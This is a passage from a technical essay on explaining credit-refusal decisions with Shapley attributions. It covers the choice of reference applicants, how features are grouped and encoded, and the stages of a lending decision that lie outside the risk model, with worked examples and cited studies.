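The nearest accepted point is the most favourable to the applicant because it requires the smallest changes. Nair and colleagues worry that a reference that differs for every applicant would be hard to explain to many customers. Also, in a linear model whose features can take any value, the shortest route to the threshold runs in the same direction from every refused record, so every refused applicant would get the same ranking of reasons. Someone who had never missed a payment could be told that her payment record counted against her. Nair and colleagues also suggest searching only along features the applicant can change, as in the last row of the table. This gives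 the applicant in the table useful advice, but it leaves out her missed payment, which raised her score more than anything else when she was compared with the average applicant.

### Real accepted applicants

Comparing a refused applicant with real accepted applicants avoids references that nobody could match. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, tried this on Lending Club data. They trained a model to predict default from five features, set a threshold that accepted only 15 percent of applications, and explained the refusal of a high-income borrower with a predicted default risk of 0.28.

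When the refused applicant was compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts got an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got 0.00. When the applicant was compared with accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, recent accounts got 0.11 and the other three got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recent accounts were the leading reason both times, so the choice of comparison group mattered only for the lesser reasons. But 85 percent of the first group would themselves have been refused, so it is a poor group for explaining a refusal.

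Merrick and Taly argue that a reference should also be relevant to the case. To explain why a student's work got a B+, they would compare it with work that got an A− rather than with everyone's.

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, make a similar argument about lending. A customer with new accounts and no mortgage may learn little from being compared with accepted customers, many of whom are homeowners with older accounts. Their method, counterfactual SHAP, keeps the interventional value function but draws the missing values from a reference population chosen for each refused applicant. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) likewise classifies counterfactual SHAP as an extension of the version of SHAP that draws references at random.

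In their experiments, Albini and colleagues compared each applicant with the 100 most similar training records that the model would accept. To measure similarity, they converted each feature to a percentile rank and added up the differences.

The sign of an attribution does not show whether to raise or lower a feature, so the method adds an arrow for each feature. The arrow points up if the accepted neighbours' average value is higher than the refused applicant's, and down if it is lower.

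Albini and colleagues tested counterfactual SHAP on home equity credit lines, Lending Club loans and wine ratings, with up to 4,000 rejected records from each data set. They simulated changing only the few features with the largest positive attributions, in the direction of the arrows, until the decision changed, and measured the total movement in percentile ranks. On all three data sets, counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller total movement more often than a larger one, whether the alternative reference was the whole training set, the records with the other outcome or the records with the other prediction.

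The experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference, though. Ordinary SHAP does not indicate which direction to change each feature, so Albini and colleagues gave it one set of directions for everybody, based on each feature's correlation with the outcome. Counterfactual SHAP had directions fitted to each person, so some of its advantage may come from better directions rather than better attributions. The test also rewards reaching acceptance through small changes, which nearby accepted records are well suited to identify. If real people behave like the simulated ones, the experiment is good evidence that such references suit an applicant who wants to know what to change. It is weaker evidence about which entries in her file best explain the refusal.

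### Changing the references in simulated credit files

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the main reason for a refusal changes when the refused applicant is compared with one group of accepted applicants rather than another. They used simulated credit files so that the true relation between a file and the risk of default would be known. Three hidden factors (financial stress, credit maturity and credit seeking) shaped each file, and a fixed formula turned the file into a probability of default. The overall default rate was 8.7 percent.

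They repeated the simulation five times, with 300,000 files each time. In each replicate, they trained a gradient-boosted model (an ensemble of decision trees built one after another) on 100,000 files. They set the threshold to refuse the riskiest 20 percent and explained 400 refusals. They computed attributions for six blocks of related features, such as delinquency or revolving credit (mostly credit cards), rather than for single features.

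The references came from a band of applicants who had only just passed, with scores no more than 0.3 in log odds below the threshold. Each replicate had between 2,199 and 2,564 of them. Sudjianto and Burakov compared every refused applicant with 50 references and averaged the 50 attributions. They chose the references in two ways:

- Score-band references were a random sample from the band.
- Proximity references were the people in the band most similar to the applicant, judged by how many of the model's trees sorted both records into the same final group.

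Switching from score-band to proximity references changed the leading block for 32 percent of applicants. In 11 percent of cases it changed from delinquency to revolving credit, and in 5 percent the other way. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the score-band references but replaced the fitted model with the true formula, the leading block changed for only 6.8 percent of applicants. Training the model with either of two other gradient-boosting programs changed it for 3 to 6 percent.

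The overall figures changed less than the reasons given to individual applicants. Delinquency was the main reason for 57 percent of applicants with score-band references and 51 percent with proximity references, while revolving credit was the main reason for 26 percent and 33 percent, respectively. A lender that monitored only how often it gave each reason could miss that a third of applicants would have received a different one.

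Some of the 32 percent may be due to chance, since another random draw of 50 score-band references could also reorder blocks with similar contributions. Hwang and colleagues saw this kind of instability when they resampled background records. None of the 93.2 percent comes from a different draw, because both models used the same references. But it depends on a model that fitted well, and Sudjianto and Burakov did not test a badly specified one. They also built interactions into the simulated files, so neither percentage is an estimate for a real lender.

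### The same refusal with a different main reason

One refused applicant in the simulation had an account at least 90 days past due, had last been delinquent a month earlier, and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant as an extreme case, the one with the largest shift from delinquency to revolving credit.

| | Applicant | Score-band references | Proximity references |
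|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilization | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Any account 30 or more days past due | Yes | 54% | 100% |
| Average accounts 90 or more days past due | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Average age of oldest account, months | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| Contribution of delinquency | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap in log odds | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

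On average, the score-band references use as much of their credit as the applicant does, but most have far better payment records. Delinquency therefore contributes 1.87, which is more than the gap, and favourable contributions from other blocks offset part of it. Every proximity reference also has a delinquency, so delinquency contributes only 0.61 when they are used. These references have about the same credit limit as the applicant but half the balance, and the contribution of revolving credit rises from −0.07 to 1.14.

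The total gap hardly changes because both groups come from the same narrow band of scores. Neither the size of the gap nor the fact that the contributions add up to it is a reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

The +0.40 for file age looks odd, because it counts a credit history of more than 24 years against the applicant. It comes from one of the built-in interactions. In this simulation, a young file lowers the risk when utilization is above about 18 percent. For a reference r, the true formula gives file age a contribution of

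$$(\tau_x-\tau_r)\Bigl(0.6-3.4\,\frac{u_x+u_r}{2}\Bigr)$$

where u is utilization and τ is close to 1 for a young file and close to 0 for an old one. This is the two-feature interaction formula again. The applicant's τ is close to 0, and many score-band references have young files, so the first factor is negative on average. With utilization around 53 percent the second factor is negative as well, and their product is positive. Most proximity references have old files, which makes the first factor nearly zero. A notice based on the score-band comparison could correctly report the model's arithmetic and still give the false impression that long credit histories are generally bad.

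The −0.07 for revolving credit may also mislead, because a small average can come from large positive and negative attributions that cancel. Merrick and Taly found this in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals for a prediction of 210, yet it had the largest attribution in absolute value in more than 60 percent of the comparisons with single references. They recommend checking how widely the attributions vary before relying on an average, or grouping references that give similar attributions and reporting each group separately. A lender comparing an applicant with 50 people could do the same.

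### What could justify a reference

The Shapley axioms apply only once a reference group has been chosen, so they can't be used to choose between the two groups. Sudjianto and Burakov describe the choice between their two groups as a policy decision that can't be derived from the attribution.

If an applicant wants to know why the lender refused her when it accepted others, the references should be people it accepted. Comparing her with an average over all applicants would not answer that question, although the methods US rules describe for selecting reasons include comparisons with all applicants as well as with people at or slightly above the passing score. People who only just passed are especially relevant to a refusal because they show what the lender was willing to accept.

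How closely the comparison applicants should resemble the refused applicant is harder to settle. Close matches can point to smaller changes, and Albini and colleagues argue that a customer can relate to people like herself more easily than to a whole training set. But matching removes from the explanation any features the applicant shares with the people she is compared with. If a lender compared applicants only with accepted people from the same postcode, postcode would never appear as a reason, however heavily the model relied on it. The proximity references had a similar effect on delinquency. It is useful to know that a person with a delinquency can still get a loan, but this applicant's delinquency still helped raise the score.

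Watson proposes choosing the reference according to the purposes of the person asking. Two applicants with identical files may prefer different explanations if one wants to save more and the other wants to go back to school. Watson's extra axiom, "rationality", selects the reference whose attributions lead to the highest expected benefit for the person asking.

This rule can select the comparison that most strongly supports a person's claim, whether or not the claim is true. In an example from criminal justice, a young Black defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Suing is worth 5 to him if the program is biased and −1 if it is not, so if the probability of bias is p, the expected value of suing is 6p − 1. He would sue whether he was compared with the usual reference or with a group of 356 lower-scoring defendants.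 Watson prefers the lower-scoring group because it gives race more weight, which raises p and therefore the expected value of suing.

Watson anticipates the objection that letting people choose the reference group invites confirmation bias. Watson replies that sometimes no records will fit the group someone wants, and that when only a few do, the estimates will be unstable and should fail a proper statistical test. These limits do not prevent the bias when a convenient group is large, as it was here. Watson's best reply is that people must state which reference group they used, so that others can dispute it.

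That requirement matters even more for lenders, who usually choose the reference for their own refusals. A lender that chose it after seeing the results could avoid giving an awkward reason without making any arithmetical error. Fixing the rule in advance and using it for every applicant would prevent this. The lender could also run both comparisons. In the simulation, both gave the same leading block for 68 percent of applicants, so the main reason for those applicants does not depend on which of the two groups the lender prefers. For the applicant in the table, the lender could truthfully write in the notice that delinquency was the main disadvantage compared with people who had narrowly passed, and that heavy use of revolving credit was the main disadvantage compared with those among them who had similar files.

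## Choosing the units of explanation

The "revolving credit" in that notice is a group of columns from the credit file, including card balance, credit limit and utilization, and is not itself an input of the lender's model. Sudjianto and Burakov combined these columns and gave the group one number, whereas attribution programs normally give a number to every column the model receives. An applicant would recognise some of these columns, such as her income. Others were created for the model, such as a ratio of two amounts, a yes/no code for being aged 25 to 34, a flag for a field she left blank, or another model's output.

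In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) describe how such columns can confuse people. They worked with social workers who screen reports of child abuse with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model computes from more than 400 features. When the researchers showed the screeners each feature's contribution, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". In another case, two parents' missing dates of birth significantly lowered the risk, and one expert could not imagine how missing dates could be protective.

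### One column or two

Suppose utilization adds 0.9 to a refused applicant's log odds and income adds 0.6. The lender then buys a second utilization figure from another credit bureau and retrains the model, which splits the old weight evenly between the two figures. The figures are so similar that no score changes.

| | One utilization column | Two utilization columns |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization, bureau A | +0.90 | +0.45 |
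| Utilization, bureau B | | +0.45 |
| Income | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Income is now the top reason for the refusal, although neither the applicant's finances nor her score has changed. Credit models often contain many overlapping features, and *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect on a larger scale. Highly dependent features share their credit and rank lower, so less informative features that are independent move up.

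If training had instead put all the weight on bureau A's figure, that column's interventional attribution would have stayed at 0.9, while conditional attributions would still have split the credit about evenly.

Adding the two utilization columns restores the 0.9, but a lender can also change the ranking by merging features. If the invented lender reported the refused woman's utilization (0.30) and history (0.10) together as "use and length of credit", that item would tie with her missed payment. Merging can also make a reason disappear, because a feature that adds 0.5 and another that subtracts 0.5 cancel out when grouped.

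### Why a group's share can differ from the sum

Adding the attributions worked for the duplicates because the model adds up their effects. It can fail when features interact. Take f = x₁·x₂·x₃, with every feature at 0 in the reference and at 1 for the applicant. The output stays at 0 until the last feature enters, so the last feature gets credit for the full increase of 1. Each feature enters last in a third of the orders, so each gets an attribution of 1/3.

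If we treat x₁ and x₂ as one unit, there are only two units to order. Each enters last in half of the orderings, so the pair gets 1/2 rather than 2/3. The share of x₃ rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though x₃ is not in the group.

The usual Shapley formula gives the pair's value, with groups in place of features. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) recommend this over adding up the separate values. It also requires much less computation, since putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than ten trillion.

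Jullum and colleagues prove that both methods give the same answer if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. They broke these conditions in simulations with ten features. In linear models, the two answers differed more as the correlation between features grew. Adding products of two features from different groups had little effect, because each product still involves only two units after grouping. They also report large differences for more complicated two-feature interactions, even with independent features. The same argument rules out such differences for exact values, so sampling error in their estimates is a likely cause.

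A group value does not show how much each member contributed. The Owen value, another method from game theory, gives each member its own share. It averages over only the orders in which the members of each group enter consecutively. In the product example, this excludes the two orders in which x₃ enters between x₁ and x₂.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ and x₂ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
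| Group Shapley value | | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Owen values of a group's members always add up to the group's Shapley value. A lender could therefore rank the groups and then name the member with the largest share.

### Categories turned into columns

Many models cannot take a categorical variable such as housing status as an input. A common solution, called one-hot coding, is to make a yes/no column for each category. With the columns "owns", "mortgage" and "rents", a renter's code is (0, 0, 1) and an outright owner's is (1, 0, 0).

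When an attribution program compares a renter with an owner, it replaces these columns one at a time. If it puts only the renter's "rents" value into the owner's record, it gets (1, 0, 1), someone who both owns and rents. If it replaces only the "owns" value, it gets (0, 0, 0), someone in no category. The model scores these records too, and the attribution depends on those scores.

Suppose one model multiplies "late payment" by "rents", while another multiplies the result by (1 − "owns") as well. No real renter has a 1 under "owns", so the two models agree about every possible applicant. Compare a renter who paid late with an owner who did not:

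| | Late payment | Housing, columns added up | Housing, as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment × rents | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Late payment × rents × (1 − owns) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The second row repeats the product example, with two of its three features describing the same fact. A lender that added up the columns would name housing as the main reason under one model but not the other. Treating housing as one unit gives the same answer for both models.

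In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) call it a "common misconception" that a categorical feature's attribution can be found by adding up the Shapley values of its encoded columns. They prove that adding up the columns' Owen values instead gives the original feature's interventional Shapley value.

Conditional attributions have the same problem, although they never use impossible codes. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, tested this on a model with one three-level categorical feature and three numerical features. For one record, the sign of the categorical feature's summed Shapley value depended on whether they made a column for every level or left one out, and the numerical features' Shapley values changed too. This happens because each extra column adds to the number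 of orders in which part of the categorical feature enters before other features.

One-hot coding can also produce odd reasons for a prediction. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose predicted risk of lung cancer is low both because "smoker = no" is 1 and because "smoker = yes" is 0. The extra columns slow the calculation as well. In the simulations in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas, 2020), the methods that needed one-hot coding required too much computation with more than four categorical features.

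### Balance, limit and utilization

Sudjianto and Burakov replace balance, limit and utilization together because changing one alone produces impossible records. They add that a lender who already knew the balance and limit would learn nothing new from utilization.

The block's number does not show which of the three to name. Suppose the woman refused by the invented lender owes $6,000 on a $10,000 limit, which gives her utilization of 60 percent. Each of these three accepted applicants uses 15 percent of their credit:

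| Accepted applicant | Balance | Limit | Block's contribution | What differs from her record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,500 | $10,000 | +0.45 | Balance |
| B | $6,000 | $40,000 | +0.45 | Limit |
| C | $3,000 | $20,000 | +0.45 | Both |

The block gets 0.45 in each comparison. She owes too much compared with A, but compared with B she owes the same amount and has a lower limit, which her card company sets. Owen values could divide the 0.45 among the three columns, but calculating them requires replacing only part of the block, which creates impossible records again.

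Another option is to attribute the score to balance and limit alone and recalculate utilization after every replacement, so that every record in the calculation is possible. In the comparison with C, whose utilization is 0.15, changing the balance first raises utilization to 6,000/20,000 = 0.30, and then changing the limit raises it to 0.60. The balance therefore adds 0.15 and the limit adds 0.30. Changing the limit first reverses these amounts, so each input gets an average of 0.225.

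Instead of the balance and limit, a bank could equally record the balance and the credit still available, which is $4,000 for the woman and $17,000 for C. Utilization is then balance/(balance + available credit). The same calculation gives about 0.14 to the balance and 0.31 to the available credit. The balance's share falls from half to less than a third, although the two descriptions contain the same information. Paying off $1,000 changes both the balance and the available credit, so balance and limit are the more natural pair for an applicant thinking about what to repay.

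### Letting the data choose the groups

The groups so far came from someone's knowledge of what the columns mean. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the US lender Discover Financial Services, propose forming them from the data instead. Their method measures how strongly the features in each pair depend on each other, including through nonlinear relationships, and repeatedly merges the most closely related features or groups. The user then cuts the resulting tree of nested groups at a chosen strength of dependence.

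The main advantage of grouping features is that it can make the choice of value function matter less. If the groups are independent of each other, each group's interventional and conditional Shapley values are equal, even when the model contains interactions between groups. The choice of how to fill in missing features then affects only how a group's value is divided among its features. If the groups are weakly dependent, the two values are approximately equal.

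However, a statistical group may have no name that an applicant would understand. If card companies give higher limits to people with higher incomes, the method could put income and credit limit together. A notice naming this group would leave the applicant guessing whether to report another source of income or ask for a higher limit. Someone also has to decide where to cut the tree, and a lower cut gives fewer and broader reasons. Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for grouping and suggest computing explanations with several groupings.

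Groups based on meaning can also be too broad. Jullum and colleagues applied their method to 10,302 car insurance records, dividing 23 features into personal information, track record and car information. For a single mother of four with a 27-mile drive to work, personal information raised the predicted chance of a claim the most. They find this unsurprising given her commute and the two children who drive. But the group also includes her income, gender and marital status, and we can't tell from its value which of these features mattered.

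### Attributing to the raw inputs

The calculation with balance and limit treated the formula for utilization as part of the model. A lender can do the same with all its preprocessing. If T converts an application into columns and g computes a score from them, the program explains

$$f(x)=g(T(x))$$

This set-up replaces entries in the original application x, and T then recomputes the columns. Changing "rents" to "owns" changes all the housing columns at once, so the two housing models above get the same explanation. Hwang and colleagues used this set-up in their experiments on repeated SHAP runs to get one number for each original feature from every type of model. The set-up does not help when the original entries overlap, as the two bureaus' utilization figures do.

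Amoukou and colleagues prove that a feature's exact Shapley value stays the same under any smooth, reversible change to the feature, provided the model still gives the same scores. A lender that switches from income in dollars to the logarithm of income therefore gets the same attribution, although the model's slope with respect to income would change. The result doesn't cover sorting incomes into bins, because binning discards information.

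The approach becomes harder when one of the inputs is another company's model. A bank may use a credit score without having access to the formula behind it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, offer a way to pass the attribution back. Suppose the credit score contributes 0.60 to the applicant's log odds at the bank. Her credit score is 80 points below the reference applicant's, with late payments accounting for 60 of the points and inquiries for 20. The method divides the 0.60 in the same proportions:

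$$0.60\times\tfrac{60}{80}=0.45\qquad 0.60\times\tfrac{20}{80}=0.15$$

The two companies need to share attributions for the same reference applicants, but neither has to reveal its model.

This method approximates the Shapley values of the two models combined. Suppose another applicant loses 60 points for late payments and gains 60 for a long history, so her credit score equals the reference applicant's. The credit score then contributes nothing in the bank's model, so the method gives zero to both late payments and history. Applying the Shapley formula directly to the combined model could give them large values with opposite signs.

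Other software converts an explanation after computing it. *Pyreal* (2023) converts both data and explanations between the columns a model needs and features that people can read. The result is easier to read, but if a conversion adds up the attributions of one-hot columns, the total can still differ from the attribution computed for the original categorical feature as a whole.

### Hiding the importance of age

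Hwang, Bell and colleagues studied how much a company could change an explanation through ordinary data preparation. They used two US census datasets from Virginia. One had 46,144 people and eight features for predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other had 25,524 people and 16 features for predicting public health insurance coverage. Both models were ensembles of decision trees.

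In one set of tests, researchers sorted ages into bins and trained a new model for each set of bins. Using fewer bins generally lowered the importance SHAP assigned to age. On the income data, age's rank changed by as many as 20 places for some people. The data has only eight features, but the ranking included one-hot columns. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. The smaller attributions may be accurate, because a model given only whether someone is under 50 can't use age as finely as one given the exact number.

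The other tests kept the original model and changed only the data given to the explanation program. In one test, the researchers sorted ages into 12 equally wide bins and replaced each age with the median of its bin. Age dropped from first to fifth in one person's explanation. They then used an optimizer to search for the bin boundaries that would push age as far down the ranking as possible. The optimized bins usually pushed age lower than equally wide bins did, especially when there were few bins.

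They call an explanation faithful if its contributions add up to the same yes-or-no prediction that the model made. With two age bins, 88.6 percent of explanations were faithful on the income data and 94.4 percent on the insurance data. With seven bins, the figures rose to 94.6 and 97.4 percent. Even in the best of these results, more than one person in 40 got an explanation that added up to the opposite prediction.

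An explanation can pass this test and still describe the wrong score. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.02 to the log odds for every year an applicant is below the average age of 45. A 25-year-old gets +0.40 for her age. If the explanation program puts her in an "under 50" bin and treats her as 40, she gets only +0.10, and her contributions add up to a score 0.30 below her real one. The explanation still counts as faithful as long as both scores lead to a refusal. An auditor could detect the change by comparing this total with the score the lender used. But in the scenario Hwang and colleagues consider, the auditor receives only the prepared data and could not tell that the age had been altered.

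They also merged racial categories. On the insurance data, putting Black and White people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero, while at least 98 percent of explanations remained faithful. However, they measured the importance of race by adding up its one-hot columns. Merging categories leaves fewer columns to add, so some of the drop could come from that rather than from the lost information.

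Checking that the contributions add up to the score would not expose every change of units. When the lender split utilization into two columns, the total was still correct, but income moved to the top. An examiner would have to see the list of columns and how the lender made them. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model.

### Units for developers and units for applicants

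Someone looking for faults in a model needs attributions for its actual columns. In the child welfare model, for example, an unexpected contribution from the flag for missing dates of birth may point to a problem in how the agency collects its data. The developers might never have noticed that contribution if they had merged the flag into a broader feature called "parents' details". Column-level attributions also stay closest to what the model computes, and anyone who can run the model can check them.

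Applicants and the people making decisions about them usually need explanations in familiar terms. Zytek and colleagues recommend undoing many of the steps that prepare data for a model, so that an explanation gives a category as "female" rather than "gender is female: TRUE" and an income in dollars rather than standard deviations. They also recommend grouping values into meaningful bins. The child welfare screeners, for instance, thought in terms of infants, toddlers and teenagers. Broader features are not always clearer, though. Doctors in another of their projects found some averages less useful than the original signals, such as pulse.

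The evidence for these recommendations comes mainly from five projects with professionals such as social workers, doctors and security analysts, so it doesn't show which features a refused borrower would understand best. Zytek and colleagues also reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features. Only 30 gave any definition, and only one measured interpretability directly by testing users.

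Familiar names can mislead an applicant if the lender applies them carelessly. Suppose she leaves the income field blank. The lender's software fills in the average income and sets a "missing income" flag, which adds 0.5 to her log odds. The column-level attribution is zero for income and 0.5 for the flag. If the lender groups the two under "income", she will probably conclude that she earns too little, even though the model never received her actual income. "You did not state your income" would be just as easy to understand and would correctly describe the flag.

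The best starting point for a notice to an applicant is therefore the facts in her application, with the preprocessing treated as part of the model. The lender should group facts only when they overlap or can't vary separately, and should choose the groups before it sees the results. It also needs to keep the column-level attributions, because nobody can recover them from the group totals if she or an examiner asks what "revolving credit" meant in her case.

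## The parts of the decision outside the model

A lender can refuse an applicant whose risk score is good enough. Nair and colleagues' method explains decisions made by applying a threshold to a predicted default risk, but they caution that the real process is usually more complex. A person may make the decision, using the model's results as guidance. The lender may also refuse an application because it is incomplete or contains information the lender could not verify.

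The table follows a consumer loan application through a typical pipeline. The last column concerns an attribution of the risk score.

| Stage | A possible cause of refusal | Would the attribution show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and fraud checks | Her address matches no record | No |
| Credit bureau data | The bureau has mixed her file with a stranger's | Only as if the stranger's debts were hers |
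| Eligibility rules | Her credit history is shorter than the required minimum | No |
| Risk model and threshold | Her predicted default risk is too high | Yes, except for why the threshold is where it is |
| Other models | The lender expects too little profit from her | Only the part that comes from default risk |
| Price and credit limit | The lender offers much less than she asked for | Only if the offer depends on the score alone |
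| Human review | An employee doubts her stated income | No |

Earnest, a US student lender, used several of these stages. In July 2025 it settled allegations about its lending with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office for $2.5 million (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations. The settlement, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes three automated stages: a "prescreen decline", a "quick decline" and a risk score. The first two included "knockout rules", fixed criteria that applicants had to meet. The score then produced a recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate. Until 2018, underwriters (the employees who assess applications) could override both parts.

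Some European banks also use models alongside staff. In 2025, the European Central Bank held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that the scores mostly supported human decisions, although banks often automated decisions on small retail loans. Fraud models raised alerts for investigators to follow up. Many banks ran their AI models alongside older tools, at least initially. The banks disagreed about what a "human in the loop" does. At some, that person only explained the decision to customers who asked, which added no further chance to change it. The banks supplied this information themselves, and Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI's impact on banking* against generalizing from such a small sample.

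### Refused with a passing score

Suppose the invented lender also refuses anyone with less than two years of credit history. An applicant has one year of history, no missed payments and a utilization of 70 percent. Her score is −2.4 + 0.70 − 0.02 = −1.72, which corresponds to a default risk of about 15 percent. The score is below the threshold of −1.45, but the lender refuses her under the history rule.

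Compared with the average applicant, her SHAP values are +0.40 for utilization, +0.18 for history and −0.10 for missed payments. They correctly explain why her score is 0.48 above average. A notice based on them would wrongly give high utilization as the main reason for the refusal. If she paid off her card, her score would fall to −2.42 and the lender would still refuse her. Another year of history would lower her score by only 0.02, but it would get her the loan.

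History comes second on the list only because the risk model also uses it. The 0.18 measures its effect on her score, which passed. If the model left history out and the lender kept the rule, the reason for the refusal would not appear on the list.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's commentary on refusal notices, requires a lender that refuses someone because of an automatic-denial factor to disclose that factor. If a system combines scoring with human judgment, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage but an underwriter then refuses her, the reasons must be the ones the underwriter considered, even if the model used the same facts. The reasons must come from both parts only when the score falls in a gray band between acceptance and refusal and a person then decides against her.

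A lender may refuse an application before it reaches the risk model, and an attribution of the risk score cannot explain that refusal. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, until June 2023 Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. It did so at the prescreen stage, before they had submitted a full application and without assessing their ability to repay.

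### Overrides and the reasons staff record

An underwriter who overrides a model adds information or preferences that the model does not contain. At the lender Earnest, an underwriter could give better terms to an applicant who worked at a top law firm, even if the applicant's score corresponded to a higher rate. Earnest had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. The Attorney General's Office alleges that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes as a result. Two applicants with identical files would have had identical score attributions, even if different underwriters accepted one and refused the other.

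Finding out later why a person refused an applicant depends on what that person wrote down, and Earnest's records were allegedly unreliable. Staff who refused an applicant had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked reasons that had affected decisions, including some of the educational variables in Earnest's models. When the real reason was missing, staff picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons. When it failed to produce a specific one, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how the scoring model had reached that result.

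A more accurate attribution program could have helped with that last problem, but not with the menu. Staff may also use other models. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks are letting AI draft loan memos as well as score business borrowers, often without updating their own rules. If a loan officer turns down a company because of something in the memo, an attribution of the company's score will not show that reason.

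### When default risk is only half the calculation

Lenders can also use several models in one decision. According to the SME Finance Forum's *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2026), financial institutions increasingly use AI to value collateral as well as to score credit. A lender could therefore refuse a loan to a homeowner with an excellent risk score because a different model put a low value on her house.

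Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe systems that combine a predicted probability with costs and benefits and then decide on the expected profit. For a credit card, this might be

$$\text{expected profit}=(1-p)\times\text{revenue}-p\times\text{loss}$$

where p is the probability of default. Suppose one model predicts p, another predicts the revenue from a customer who repays, and a default costs the card company $2,000. The company accepts anyone with a positive expected profit.

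| | Default risk | Revenue if she repays | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 10% | $300 | $70 |
| High utilization only | 14% | $450 | $107 |
| Missed payment only | 16% | $300 | −$68 |
| Both (the refused applicant) | 20% | $450 | −$40 |

In the default model, utilization adds 4 percentage points of risk and the missed payment adds 6, so both count against the applicant. But people with high utilization also tend to pay more interest. The Shapley values for the lender's expected profit are +$32.50 for utilization and −$142.50 for the missed payment, so her high utilization worked in her favour. If she paid down her card, the lender's expected profit from her would fall from −$40 to −$68. A notice that named utilization as a reason for the refusal would therefore be wrong.

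### Who gets a letter asking for a donation

Fernández-Loría and colleagues studied a decision of this kind using data from the KDD Cup 1998, a data-mining competition. A national veterans' organization wanted to choose which households to send donation requests by post. The competition's winners had multiplied the predicted probability that a household would donate by the predicted amount it would give if it did.

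The researchers trained two models, one for each prediction, on 70 percent of the data, using the gradient-boosting program XGBoost. Both used the same 26 features, such as age, military service and past gifts. A simulated system then selected the 5 percent of the remaining households with the largest expected donations.

For one selected household, SHAP values were computed separately for each model. Only one feature, the percentage of Second World War veterans, was in the top five for both. The two lists could not show whether the household's last gift was essential to its selection, or whether a high probability of donating would have been enough without it.

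The researchers then searched for counterfactual explanations of the decision itself, using the product of the two predictions as the score. They found six, each of which included the household's average past gift, its most recent gift, and one or two other features. The feature for whether the household included a male veteran had one of the largest SHAP values but appeared in none of the six explanations. The average past gift appeared in all of them, although its SHAP value for the predicted amount was negative.

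Fernández-Loría and colleagues attribute this to averaging over orders, which also hid the influence of utilization in one of their three-feature systems. However, they compared SHAP values for the separate models with counterfactual explanations for the product. Average past gift is also an input to the probability model, so part of the disagreement could come from explaining different quantities. SHAP values for the expected donation would have separated the two causes, but they report none. They also describe only one household. Still, the case shows that explaining each model correctly may not be enough to explain a decision that uses both.

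### Passing an attribution from one company to another

Models can also work in series, with one company's score becoming an input to another company's model. The proportional method of Chen and colleagues, introduced earlier with a credit score that contributed 0.60, can be written as a general formula. Let s(x) and s(r) be the credit scores of the applicant and a reference applicant, and let ψₛ be the contribution of the credit score in the bank's model. If entry j in the credit file contributes φⱼ to the difference between the credit scores, its share of the bank's result is

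$$\psi_j=\phi_j\times\frac{\psi_s}{s(x)-s(r)}$$

The fraction converts credit score points into units of the bank's score, and the method sets it to zero when the two credit scores are equal. The φⱼ add up to s(x) − s(r), so the ψⱼ add up to ψₛ. For a longer series, each company applies the same step to the contribution it receives. Since the fraction depends on the reference, the companies must repeat the calculation for each reference applicant and average the results at the end.

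Chen and colleagues tested the method on data about home equity credit lines. They divided 22 features among a simulated fraud model, a simulated credit model and a bank. The bank's model used the two scores and its own features to predict who would repay. Explaining that model alone showed both scores were extremely important. Passing the attributions back through the fraud and credit models showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since her last delinquency.

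The researchers also replaced the five highest-ranked features and measured how much the prediction changed. Their method did about as well as the best methods that query the whole pipeline, and was several orders of magnitude faster. But no separate companies took part, and the researchers simplified the task by removing an external risk estimate from the original data because it was opaque.

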